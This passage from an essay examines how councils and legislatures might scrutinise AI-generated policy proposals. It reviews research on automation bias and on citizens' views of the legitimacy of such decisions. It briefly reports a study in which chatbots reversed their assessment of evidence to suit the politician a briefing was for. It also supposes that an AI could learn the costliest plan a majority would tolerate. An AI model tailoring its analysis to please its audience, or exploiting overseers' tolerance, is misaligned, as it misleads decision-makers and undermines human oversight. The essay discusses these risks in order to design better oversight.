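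That criticism is political, and legislators are supposed to ignore politics when they judge a plan. According to the Greater Des Moines Partnership, state law lets them consider only whether its districts are compact, connected and equal in population. But senators know where they live and who votes for them, even if the staff are not allowed to look it up. As with the Mexican parties' counterproposals, a member can give a technical reason for a vote cast for a different reason.

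Iowa's high rejection rate is weak evidence of careful scrutiny, because the four rejected plans may have been good maps that were inconvenient for the majority. The votes do show that legislators will use a veto when the result affects them personally and they can expect another plan in a few weeks.

Iowa legislators may have left the third plan alone because altering it would have been risky. Bleeding Heartland, a state politics website, argued in 2021 that a partisan amendment would surely bring a lawsuit and national news coverage. The state's Supreme Court takes over if the legislature fails to enact a plan. Legislators who want a better map can reject the first plan fairly safely, but trying to draw their own is riskier.

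### Changes before the vote

Defenders of low rejection rates say that officials anticipate members' objections and revise their drafts before the vote. As the setter model showed, an approval rate can neither prove nor disprove this, but other records give some indication of how much officials revise.

The best evidence comes from Britain's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the legality and drafting of instruments. Its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (April 2026) reports that the committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and drew Parliament's attention to 138. Only one of the 138 was a draft under the affirmative procedure. Departments routinely show those drafts to the committee's lawyers before Parliament receives them, which leaves time to fix mistakes. If such drafts made up even a fifth of the instruments examined and were flagged at the same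 rate as the rest, they would have accounted for about 28 of the 138.

Early review therefore seems to work, although departments may also take more care over drafts that Parliament must vote on. But the committee does not assess policy, so its members, like the lawyer who reviewed Porto Alegre's water-meter bill, can approve a bad idea if the draft is legally sound.

Ministers have also given way on procedure when they didn't have to. In 2018 two committees began sorting some of the instruments for leaving the European Union, and could recommend, but not require, that an instrument receive express approval. Many of their recommendations concerned the same instruments. By mid-November ministers had accepted all ten recommendations they had answered, according to the Constitution Committee.

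There is less sign that departments adjust their policies to suit MPs. They have little reason to fear a Commons vote on an instrument, since they last lost one in 1979. Lord Hope of Craighead, who led the independent members of the Lords, called many of the debates there "empty shadowboxing" because the government was not going to act on what members said. If departments had already dealt with MPs' objections, the opposition would also have had less reason to ask for debates in 2019–21. But MPs tabled motions against less than 2 percent of the negative instruments in that session, and it is unclear from the figures whether most were harmless or nobody had time to read them.

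Ministers rarely back down publicly. Between November 2023 and May 2024 they withdrew only 7 of 459 instruments, and they sent 6 of those back to Parliament, according to England. Some withdrawals have little to do with members' views, because departments also withdraw instruments to correct their own errors. In one week of the previous Parliament, departments had to withdraw and replace 35 percent of the instruments that came before both Houses because of errors. Departments that expected close scrutiny would presumably have caught more of these errors beforehand.

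The Lords have more influence on policy. Blackwell argued that their power to reject instruments gives their committees leverage and makes departments more attentive. The abandoned tax credit cuts support this, because a department that has lost once has reason to ask what the Lords will accept next time. To measure the effect, researchers would need drafts from before and after those conversations, but departments don't normally publish them.

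Another defence is that members delegate on purpose, so a low rejection rate is what they wanted. This fits the base closures well, because Congress had decided what to hand over, for how long, and how opponents could force a vote. British instruments fit only partly. The Constitution Committee accepted that Parliament will rarely want to block technical rules within a policy it has already approved, but objected that ministers also use instruments for significant policy decisions. The Hansard Society points out that no binding rules limit what instruments may cover. MPs who pass a vaguely worded Act may find years later that they delegated much more than they meant to.

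### Why Iowa's legislators reject more

Iowa's staff can't tailor a map to the votes they need, because they are barred from using the necessary political data. British ministers, by contrast, know their own MPs well. The model of a proposer who knows nothing about the people voting on the proposal predicts frequent vetoes, and Iowa's record fits it. The state's rejections may be due as much to the staff's lack of information as to legislators' careful reading.

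Rejecting a map drawn by staff also doesn't embarrass any party leader. A British MP who votes against a statutory instrument risks their career, even if the instrument only sets a minor rule, such as one on pension forms. The Constitution Committee urged ministers to stop treating a defeat as momentous, since they can always submit a revised instrument, but governments have found it easier to avoid defeats altogether.

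Time and attention also affect how often legislatures reject proposals. Iowa's legislators vote on a map once a decade, and each can judge part of it without staff because they know their own district. Ministers laid an average of 18 instruments a week before Parliament in 2023–24, mostly on subjects that few MPs know well. The Hansard Society says MPs have much less staff support for this work than for examining policy or spending. The Lords do have a committee that reviews the policy in each instrument, which is probably one reason they take the task more seriously than MPs do.

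The status quo matters less in these cases than in the setter model. Most members of Congress could tolerate keeping every base open, and MPs can often tolerate an old regulation, yet both groups hardly ever rejected the alternative. Iowa legislators can't keep the old map, because districts must have equal populations after each census, but they still reject plans because they expect to get another one. A council would be freer to refuse an AI's bus plan in March if it knew that a different one would arrive in April, well before the money ran out.

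The chance to amend probably helps even when nobody uses it. The staff in Iowa lose control of the third plan if legislators dislike the first two. Complaints from MPs don't expose British ministers to the same risk.

### When the proposer is a machine

MPs can put up with weak scrutiny of statutory instruments partly because they have other ways to hold a minister to account. They can question the minister in the Commons, the prime minister can dismiss one who keeps making mistakes, and voters can remove the whole government. These checks don't work the same way on an AI system, which can answer councillors' questions but has no post or reputation to lose if its answers are wrong. A council would need a named person, such as the head of the transport office, to defend each plan in public and answer for it afterwards.

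Iowa's staff don't face voters either, and legislators trust them largely because the rules limit what they may take into account. A city could similarly keep councillors' voting records and speeches out of the AI's data. The system could not then work out the most expensive plan a majority would tolerate and propose it, though the council would have to reject more plans. This would work only if the operators also stopped training the system on which plans had passed.

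Proposals should be easier to reject when a machine writes them, because rejection ends nobody's career and a new plan could take minutes instead of the 16 days it took in Iowa. A council that still approved 99.99 percent of proposals would have less excuse than the House of Commons. But if the mayor had bought the system and promised results, the mayor's party might treat each rejection as a defeat, and the council could end up rejecting as rarely as the Commons does. Quick redrafting also lets the operators resubmit almost the same plan repeatedly until opponents give up. Iowa's legislators have some protection against this, because after two rejections they can change the plan themselves.

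Busy councillors can easily put off dismissing an AI, particularly once the city relies on it. Congress avoided this problem with its base closure commissions, whose authority expired unless Congress passed a new law. If a city authorized its AI to make proposals for two years at a time, councillors who were unhappy with it could end its role by not renewing the authorization.

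## Studies of people who check AI recommendations

Voting records rarely show whether council members noticed the bad proposals, but researchers who plant a mistake in an experiment can count how many people correct it. They can also tell some participants that the advice came from a machine and others that it came from a person, which separates trust in machines from a general tendency to take advice.

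### Choosing which teacher to let go

For an experiment in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked Dutch participants to act as school board members, a role fairly close to a councillor's. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens could plausibly hold the post.

The imaginary school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest that consultants had. All of them read that the score was 95 percent accurate. The researchers ensured that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who dismissed that teacher had followed the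 score against the personnel officer's opinion.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among citizens, the differences could have been due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm's advice less often than the consultants' advice. They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had relied on an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the two sources at similar rates, 6.9 and 8.8 percent. The civil servants' lower use of the algorithm's advice therefore looks more like a reaction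 to the scandal than a lasting distrust of algorithms.

These results are only partly reassuring about automation bias. Nearly nine in ten citizens went against a score they believed to be 95 percent accurate, which may have been a mistake. The experiment measured which source people preferred, and their choices had no right answer. Participants also had a second opinion printed next to the score, while a councillor reviewing a 300-page bus plan has none unless someone writes it. Participants saw the algorithm's output only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that people may defer more after long experience with a system that performs well.

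The researchers also tested whether people are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Some of the 904 citizens saw the lowest score next to a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, and others saw it next to a Dutch one. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 12.3 percent of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch name. The evidence is fairly weak, since the difference is statistically significant only if the test ignores a possible effect in the opposite direction. Most of the difference also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. The civil servants dismissed the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name than when she had a Dutch one, 5.0 percent of the time against 8.3. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, or they may not have wanted to look prejudiced.

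A 2018 study that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges more readily accepted a low risk score for a white defendant than for a black one. On a council, such selective acceptance would often be political. A party that wants to close a library might quote the AI's cost estimate without checking it, then demand an independent review when the same system recommends closing a library in one of its own districts.

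### Harsh grades and lenient ones

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a grading task with a right answer. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list that marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A label attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI system. In some cases four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was three points too harsh. In the others only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was three points too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

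When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had made it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age and subject, the AI label made the error 0.30 points, or 22 percent, larger. When the suggestion was too lenient, the average errors were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with the AI label making the error anywhere from 0.6 points smaller to 0.4 points larger.

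Teachers were also poor at correcting a harsh grade from a colleague. On average they removed a little over half of a three-point error, even though the list in front of them made the fair grade easy to work out. When the grade was labelled as an AI's, they removed a little under half, so the label made an existing problem somewhat worse. It isn't clear how much of the problem came from seeing a suggestion, because no group graded the exercise without one.

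Goulas and colleagues think teachers see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. But they asked about the grader's competence only after the teachers had given their grades, so some teachers may have been justifying the grades they had just given. The extra deference to harsh AI grades appeared among teachers under 51, those with higher degrees and those who felt confident with technology, but not clearly among other teachers. These comparisons between groups are uncertain, but they give a city little reason to assume that its youngest and most technically confident councillors would review AI proposals best.

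For a council, a harsh recommendation might be a plan to cut a service more than the budget requires. If councillors react as the teachers did, they may let an excessive cut stand because it looks rigorous. But they may react differently, because a council has to pay for a bus route it restores, while a teacher can raise a grade without spending money.

### How a recommendation changes the standard of evidence

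The total number of mistakes can stay the same even when the kind of mistakes people make changes. Suppose two reviewers each check 50 sound plans and 50 faulty ones. One approves 36 of the sound plans and 7 of the faulty ones, and the other approves 43 sound plans and 14 faulty ones. Both make the right decision 79 times out of 100, but the second approves twice as many faulty plans.

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study such decisions, gives each reviewer two numbers. If H is the share of sound plans approved and F the share of faulty plans approved, then

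- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells sound plans from faulty ones, and it is about 1.66 for both reviewers in the example. The threshold measures how much evidence a reviewer wants before saying yes. It is 0.25 for the cautious reviewer and −0.25 for the other.

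*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an online experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants decided whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading. Some participants worked alone. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The recommendation came by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

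Accuracy was about the same in every group, but the thresholds differed. People who worked alone had a threshold of 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21, and one with an explanation by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of people who worked alone. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, although their experts were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, not professionals at work.

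The shift is also not obviously harmful. People who worked alone were so reluctant to say that a theme was present that a lower threshold may have corrected some of their caution. Saying that a theme was present is also different from agreeing with the AI. The experiment matters for councils mainly because it shows that reviewers' standards can change while their overall accuracy stays the same. If a faulty bridge is much worse than a delayed one, a council needs to know how many faulty plans it approves, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

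The result is also a reason to be wary of explanations, because the recommendation that came with one influenced people most. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about how AI systems rely on software tools, summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased people's over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For a bus plan, "Route 12 carried 40 passengers last Sunday" is a more useful explanation than a polished paragraph on why the network is efficient, because a councillor can check the passenger count against ticket records.

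### Judges, radiologists and other professionals

Studies of professionals at work give less reason to worry about blind deference. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They found at most modest effects on judges' decisions and no sign of over-reliance. Their review isn't systematic and covers mostly American courts.

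The best evidence comes from the only randomised trial so far in real courts. Judges who received a tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time and overrode the other 30 percent. Their rates of wrongly expecting someone to reoffend, or wrongly expecting them not to, were not detectably different from those of judges without the tool, so a high override rate does not by itself show good oversight.

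Judges vary in how well they override algorithms. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a minority did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. In another study, when judges departed from a tool's advice, they tended to give black offenders longer sentences. A councillor can improve a bus plan by overruling it if she knows that a hospital is about to change its shift times, but probably not if she has a vague dislike of bus lanes.

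Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. On average, the predictions didn't improve their performance, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as if the two were independent. Councillors could make the same mistake by treating a consultant's report as independent of the AI's recommendation when the report used the AI's data.

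Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why studies disagree about automation bias. Nine of the studies they collected found it and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. The bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks resembling their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were among these. With so few studies, this is only a plausible pattern, but it suggests that a lack of motivation causes a good deal of the deference seen in laboratories.

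Councillors fall between the online workers and the professionals. They care about the result and will hear about it from voters. But most have never designed a bus network, and they may have no evidence of their own about a technical plan. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that people depend more on AI when a task involves more variables or a forecast, and most plans put to a council involve both.

### Why Polish job centres rarely changed a result

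Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile got almost none. A counsellor asked the questions and entered the answers, the program chose the profile, and the counsellor could change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the early figure at just under 1 percent. Later research reports only that the rate stayed below 4 percent.

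The counsellors could have accepted nearly everything because the program was good, because they trusted it too much, or because disagreeing was too much trouble. The program probably wasn't good, since Poland's state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the ministry had tuned the formula to put a preset share of people in each profile. Staff didn't seem to trust it either. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

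Disagreeing with the system was difficult for counsellors. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept it, and when they made a change, a green message reminded them that the system recorded it. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

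An experiment with 2,784 people supports this explanation. Participants checked suggestions from an AI, and they corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Corrections took the Polish counsellors a lot of extra effort, but they apparently did not have a very favourable attitude to AI.

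The 0.58 percent override rate also leaves out the considerable judgement that counsellors used before the program produced a result. The program offered 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to get work, and homelessness wasn't among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that a counsellor might record a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills. Counsellors might also make sure that the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. The unemployed person could neither see the recorded answers nor appeal against the profile.

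A council could easily create the same imbalance. If members can approve a plan with a show of hands but must write a reasoned report to reject it, they will probably approve more plans, whatever they think of the AI. Asking for a short explanation either way would be fairer.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

One remedy is to make reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, since it forces people to think when they might otherwise just agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and concluded that they can reduce over-reliance. In the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche later reviewed, people relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. Those who formed a hypothesis and then used the AI to check it tended to rely on it more appropriately and decide more accurately.

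The remedy takes more time. In the word-puzzle experiment, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation. The first group kept a steadier threshold but wasn't more accurate overall. If a council's reviews slowed in the same proportion, a 12-minute review would take about 20 minutes, and a council that could handle 1,000 proposals a year would handle about 600. Puzzles are a poor guide to exactly how much longer a council would take, though.

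In a classification task described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice tended to rate that advice as more helpful, so their ratings were a poor measure of how well they were checking it. Councillors might well rate a procedure that lets mistakes through more highly than one that slows them down.

The same paper tested a much simpler remedy, telling people beforehand that the AI could make mistakes. At the end of the task, 93 percent of those who got the warning said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of those who didn't. But it is easier to notice that an AI sometimes errs than to find a particular error, and a warning that appears on every proposal will probably lose its effect.

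Judging first could also make some reviewers worse. The radiologists already gave the AI too little weight, and a doctor who has written down a diagnosis may be even less willing to revise it. This risk is greater for politicians. A councillor who has told a public meeting that the new bus plan must keep route 12 would find it embarrassing to accept good evidence against the route. Having councillors record their first views privately and publish them after the vote might help.

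Such records would also show how much the AI had influenced the decision. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, had 372 Danish doctors decide how to diagnose and treat patients with suspected urinary tract infections, before and after seeing a test result. Some read that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from an equally accurate standard dipstick test. Comparing each doctor's two decisions isolates the effect of seeing the result.

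Councillors can't draw up their own bus network before they see the AI's, but they could each decide how much the city should spend, which districts must keep an evening service, and how few passengers would justify closing a route. If the AI's plan then closes a route that carries more passengers than a member's limit, that member has a specific reason to ask why.

### From one reviewer to a council

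None of the experiments described here included councillors or legislators, or groups that debated a recommendation before voting on it. Applying the results to a council therefore takes some guesswork.

A group has a large advantage over a single reviewer in finding mistakes, because only one member needs to notice a mistake, provided that the others will look when that member points it out. Suppose each of ten councillors has a 20 percent chance of spotting a fault in a plan. If they read the plan independently, the chance that at least one of them spots the fault is 89 percent. As with the jury theorem, they lose this advantage if they all rely on the same summary.

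The opposition's motive to look for faults should also reduce automation bias, at least towards plans that the governing party supports. But opponents may attack every plan, good or bad, and then the majority cannot tell from their objections which plans are faulty. Opponents will be more persuasive if they show a fault that anyone can verify, such as a timetable that needs 70 buses in a city that owns 60. A claim that the AI has undervalued quiet neighbourhoods is harder to prove, even when it is true.

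Party discipline limits how much any of these remedies can help. A councillor who has seen the fault may still vote for the plan because the party has promised to pass it. That vote doesn't come from trust in the AI, so making every member judge first wouldn't change it. The few people who set the party's position most need to form an independent view, and to do so before the mayor announces the plan as an achievement.

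Voting in public could make councillors more careful or less. The Polish counsellors knew that the system recorded their changes, and this seems to have discouraged them from making any, because only disagreement attracted attention. After the benefits scandal, Dutch civil servants had good reason to fear accepting a bad recommendation instead. Voters and journalists could push councillors towards approving or vetoing plans, depending on whether they are angrier about a good plan that the council blocked or a bad one that it approved. A councillor who expects criticism can also shift the blame by saying that the AI recommended the cut.

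Staff will do much of the checking, because most councillors won't read the plan. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, describes the risk that officials pass a chatbot's answers to ministers without anyone examining the trade-offs in them. Marsh's examples come from national governments, but a council with a small staff would have even fewer people to catch the problem.

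Giving each party its own AI assistant might help less than it seems. In small-scale tests, Marsh found that telling a chatbot which politician a briefing was for could reverse its assessment of the evidence, even when the user asked for an evidence-based answer. Two party groups could each receive a briefing that agreed with them, and the debate would sound livelier even though no member had examined the plan. Staff could guard against this by leaving the politician's name and party out of their questions and by writing down their own doubts about a plan before asking for a summary.

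## How citizens judge AI proposals that politicians approve

Most residents will hear only that an AI proposed a plan and the council approved it, however carefully councillors and their staff checked it. Surveys and experiments on whether people see such decisions as legitimate can help a city predict whether residents would accept the plan.

### One budget and three procedures

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, came closest to testing the arrangement directly. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German online panel a short text about the European Union's annual budget, with a pie chart of how the 160 billion euros would be divided. Everyone saw the same chart, but the texts differed on who had decided the budget.

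One group read about the usual procedure, in which the European Commission drafts the budget, and the member states' governments and the elected European Parliament debate it and change it if necessary. Another group read that an AI calculated the best division of the money within hours, and that the EU's political institutions then debated the AI's budget and could change it. The third group read that the same AI produced the budget, auditors checked it, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner signed it without a debate.

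Respondents then rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For input legitimacy, the statements were about whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput legitimacy, they were about whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they were about whether the budget would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and whether respondents accepted the decision. The table shows how far each AI version scored above or below the version with politicians alone.

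| Measure | AI proposes, politicians debate | AI decides, officials sign |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the process (throughput) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Achieving the EU's goals (output) | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | +0.03 | −0.35 |

Compared with politicians alone, the version in which politicians debated the AI's budget did detectably worse only on citizens' influence. Compared with the version with signatures, it did better on every measure except the EU's goals, where the difference could have been due to chance.

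People rated the results of the signed budget lower even though the pie chart was identical. Starke and Lünich had expected them to credit AI with better results. This is a problem for the argument for AI proposals, which relies mostly on better results. If residents judge results partly by who made the decision, a city could improve its buses and get little credit for it.

When politicians decided alone, respondents rated citizens' influence over the EU budget at an average of 1.9 out of 5, so they already felt they had almost no say. Adding the AI lowered the score slightly. The experiment can't show how this applies to residents who know their local councillor, who might have more influence to lose or might trust the councillor to challenge the AI.

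Starke and Lünich describe the version in which two signatories approve the AI's budget as a decision by AI alone, but it includes a human approval. Respondents noticed this, rating the role of politicians at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 when politicians debated the AI's budget and 4.5 when there was no AI. The experiment therefore compares a debate with a signature, and people gave the signature much less credit. This is a concern for councils that approve plans without discussing them. But the debate also involved an elected parliament with the power to amend the budget, which the two signatories did not have, so it isn't clear whether the debate, the parliament or the power to amend made the difference. No group read about a council that could approve or reject a plan but not amend it.

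People may have judged the procedures differently on process and acceptance even though the experiment detected no difference. With about 185 people in a group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 points or more. The result for process is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.26 points to a gain of about 0.12, so a drop as large as the one for citizens' influence could have gone undetected. The panel was also unrepresentative, since its members were unpaid volunteers and 59 percent of the respondents had a higher education.

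### Where to put wind turbines

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used a more concrete decision and a larger sample. In the summer of 2022, they asked 1,205 Germans, who matched the population in age, gender and education, about sites for wind turbines. Some read that an AI proposed the sites, using geographical data and information on how much local people accepted turbines. Others read that a citizens' council selected the sites. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve them.

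The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on citizens' influence, a small effect (0.12 when standardised). The differences on process, goals and acceptance were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.06 points, and all could have been due to chance. These estimates are more precise than those from 2019 because the groups were about three times as large. The AI version is unlikely to have lost more than about 0.11 points on process or 0.17 on acceptance.

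The loss of influence may have had little to do with AI. The AI took the place of a citizens' council, which German planners do not routinely use, so respondents may have preferred a procedure in which citizens took part. Lünich and colleagues suggest that the gap might be smaller if the AI were compared with an ordinary planning office. But the result does suggest that data about residents is a poor substitute for their participation, because people felt less able to influence the decision even though the AI took local opinion into account. A city that replaced its public hearings with an analysis of complaints could expect a similar reaction.

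Respondents may also have rated the two procedures similarly because the two texts seemed rather alike. They rated the role of technology at about 3.6 out of 5 in the AI version and 3.2 in the other, compared with 4.2 and 2.1 in the EU experiment.

Lünich and colleagues also showed half of the respondents a statement by Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, that described energy as a weapon, to test whether people would accept AI more readily in a national emergency. The statement made no detectable difference to any rating or to the gap between the AI and the citizens' council. This result doesn't support the hope that urgency will excuse a hasty vote on an AI's plan, but it is weak evidence about emergencies in general, because Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months earlier and respondents probably already had energy security on their minds.

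People's acceptance of the decision depended far more on their opinion of wind power than on whether an AI or a citizens' council had chosen the sites. The standardised associations with acceptance were 0.63 and 0.02 respectively. Most residents may likewise judge a bus plan by whether it keeps their bus.

The regional authority in this experiment was not elected. Respondents might have reacted differently to approval by politicians, whom they could vote out but might also suspect of trading favours.

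### Helping politicians or replacing them

People support AI in politics much less when pollsters ask about it without describing a particular decision. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15 percent supported using AI in political decisions.

For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated two uses of AI in parliaments from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

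| Average support | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots make decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the middle of the scale. Almost half of the British respondents chose the lowest rating even for AI that only helps, and nearly four in five chose it for AI that decides.

A council that votes on AI proposals falls somewhere between these two uses. The politicians still decide, but the AI does much more than help. Residents who believe councillors study each plan might see the AI as an assistant, while those who believe councillors approve whatever they receive might see it as a replacement. In Britain, the second belief could reduce support considerably. The wording of the questions may exaggerate the gap in support between the two uses, though, since one question assumes that decisions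 will get better and the other mentions robots.

In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI help members of parliament. Lünich and colleagues found that people who trusted politicians rated both procedures for choosing wind sites more highly. Using AI is therefore unlikely to win support for a council that residents already distrust. British graduates were more favourable than other people to AI help but less favourable to AI decisions, so people who support AI help do not always want AI to decide.

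*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024) reports three British studies in which respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it in an advisory role. They thought AI, like human experts, contributed to legitimacy mainly through good results. They also found it more suitable for decisions that do not divide people by ideology. A council might therefore meet little resistance to an AI's proposed schedule for inspecting bridges, but a lot to its proposal for which libraries to close.

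Most respondents in these studies had little or no experience of a government that uses AI this way. The Germans who judged the EU budget answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released, so their answers may be a poor guide to what people think in 2026, when many use AI at work.

### More trust and less control

Efficient AI can make people trust the government more while making them feel less in control of it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,201 people in the UK three short texts each, about tax, welfare payments and bail. Some texts described the work of human officials, and others described an AI that did routine work and brought clear benefits. The rest listed the same benefits but added a warning that the state would come to depend on the AI, that its decisions would be hard to challenge, or that no one could easily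 see how it reached them.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in government averaged 3.21 after people read texts about human officials and 3.71 after they read texts about a beneficial AI. But the feeling of having lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. Among people who read any of the warnings, that feeling rose to about 5.4, and trust was lower than after the texts about human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of them wanted the state to use less AI.

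Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success". A city might win approval by using AI to provide quicker services, extend AI to more of its work, and then lose that approval once residents understood how hard it would be to go back. This warning applies to a city that has laid off its planners.

The experiment probably overstates how much opinion would worsen. The texts about human officials contained no warnings, although people can find officials hard to understand and their decisions hard to challenge. Some of the drop in trust may therefore be a reaction to reading any criticism of the government. Respondents also had to say whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" shortly after reading a paragraph implying that we are. The survey took a median of 6.5 minutes, so the answers were first impressions.

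*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll, which surveys participants before and after they learn about and discuss a subject. Participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions about refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. A control group allowed the researchers to attribute the change to the event.

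The two results are compatible, because Wuttke and colleagues gave people a paragraph about one weakness of AI, while a deliberative poll lets people weigh the weaknesses against the benefits in a particular case. A council that wants lasting support would do better to explain a proposal's weaknesses itself, at a meeting where residents can ask about them, than to let residents learn about them from a newspaper.

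### Preferring the machine

People do not always want more human involvement. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK to choose between imaginary systems for processing visas and parking permits. All the systems combined AI with human staff, but they differed in features such as accuracy, cost, the right to appeal and how much of the work the staff did. This method, called a conjoint experiment, varies several features at once so that researchers can compare how much each one matters.

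More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable to people, but it had less effect on whether they thought it fair. Cost and accuracy mattered more than human involvement, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. Respondents who read that staff had a lot of discretion over parking permits preferred staff to do less of the work, apparently because they worried that officials, as well as machines, could be biased.

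Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy or high cost, but found little evidence that it did. If the same is true of councils, a vote will not make residents overlook a system that keeps miscounting passengers. The comparison is loose, because a council voting on a budget makes rules rather than applying someone else's, as happens with a parking permit.

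In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied a more political task, redistributing money between people. Participants in their online experiment preferred an algorithm to a human for this task. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), they were satisfied with any division that followed a principle of fairness, even one they did not share, but reacted very badly to one that followed none.

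This could cause trouble for a council that amends an AI's budget. Suppose the AI gives every district the same amount per resident. To get enough votes, councillors add a playground in one district and a car park in another. The new budget may have wider political support, but residents can no longer see a principle behind it. They might think the council spoiled a fair plan, even if the changes met needs that the AI missed.

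The preference for an algorithm in this experiment seems to conflict with the British finding that people do not want AI involved in ideological decisions, since how to divide money is a highly ideological question. The results may differ because the human alternative was different. A person who divides money in an online experiment is not accountable to voters, so participants had less reason to prefer that person to a machine.

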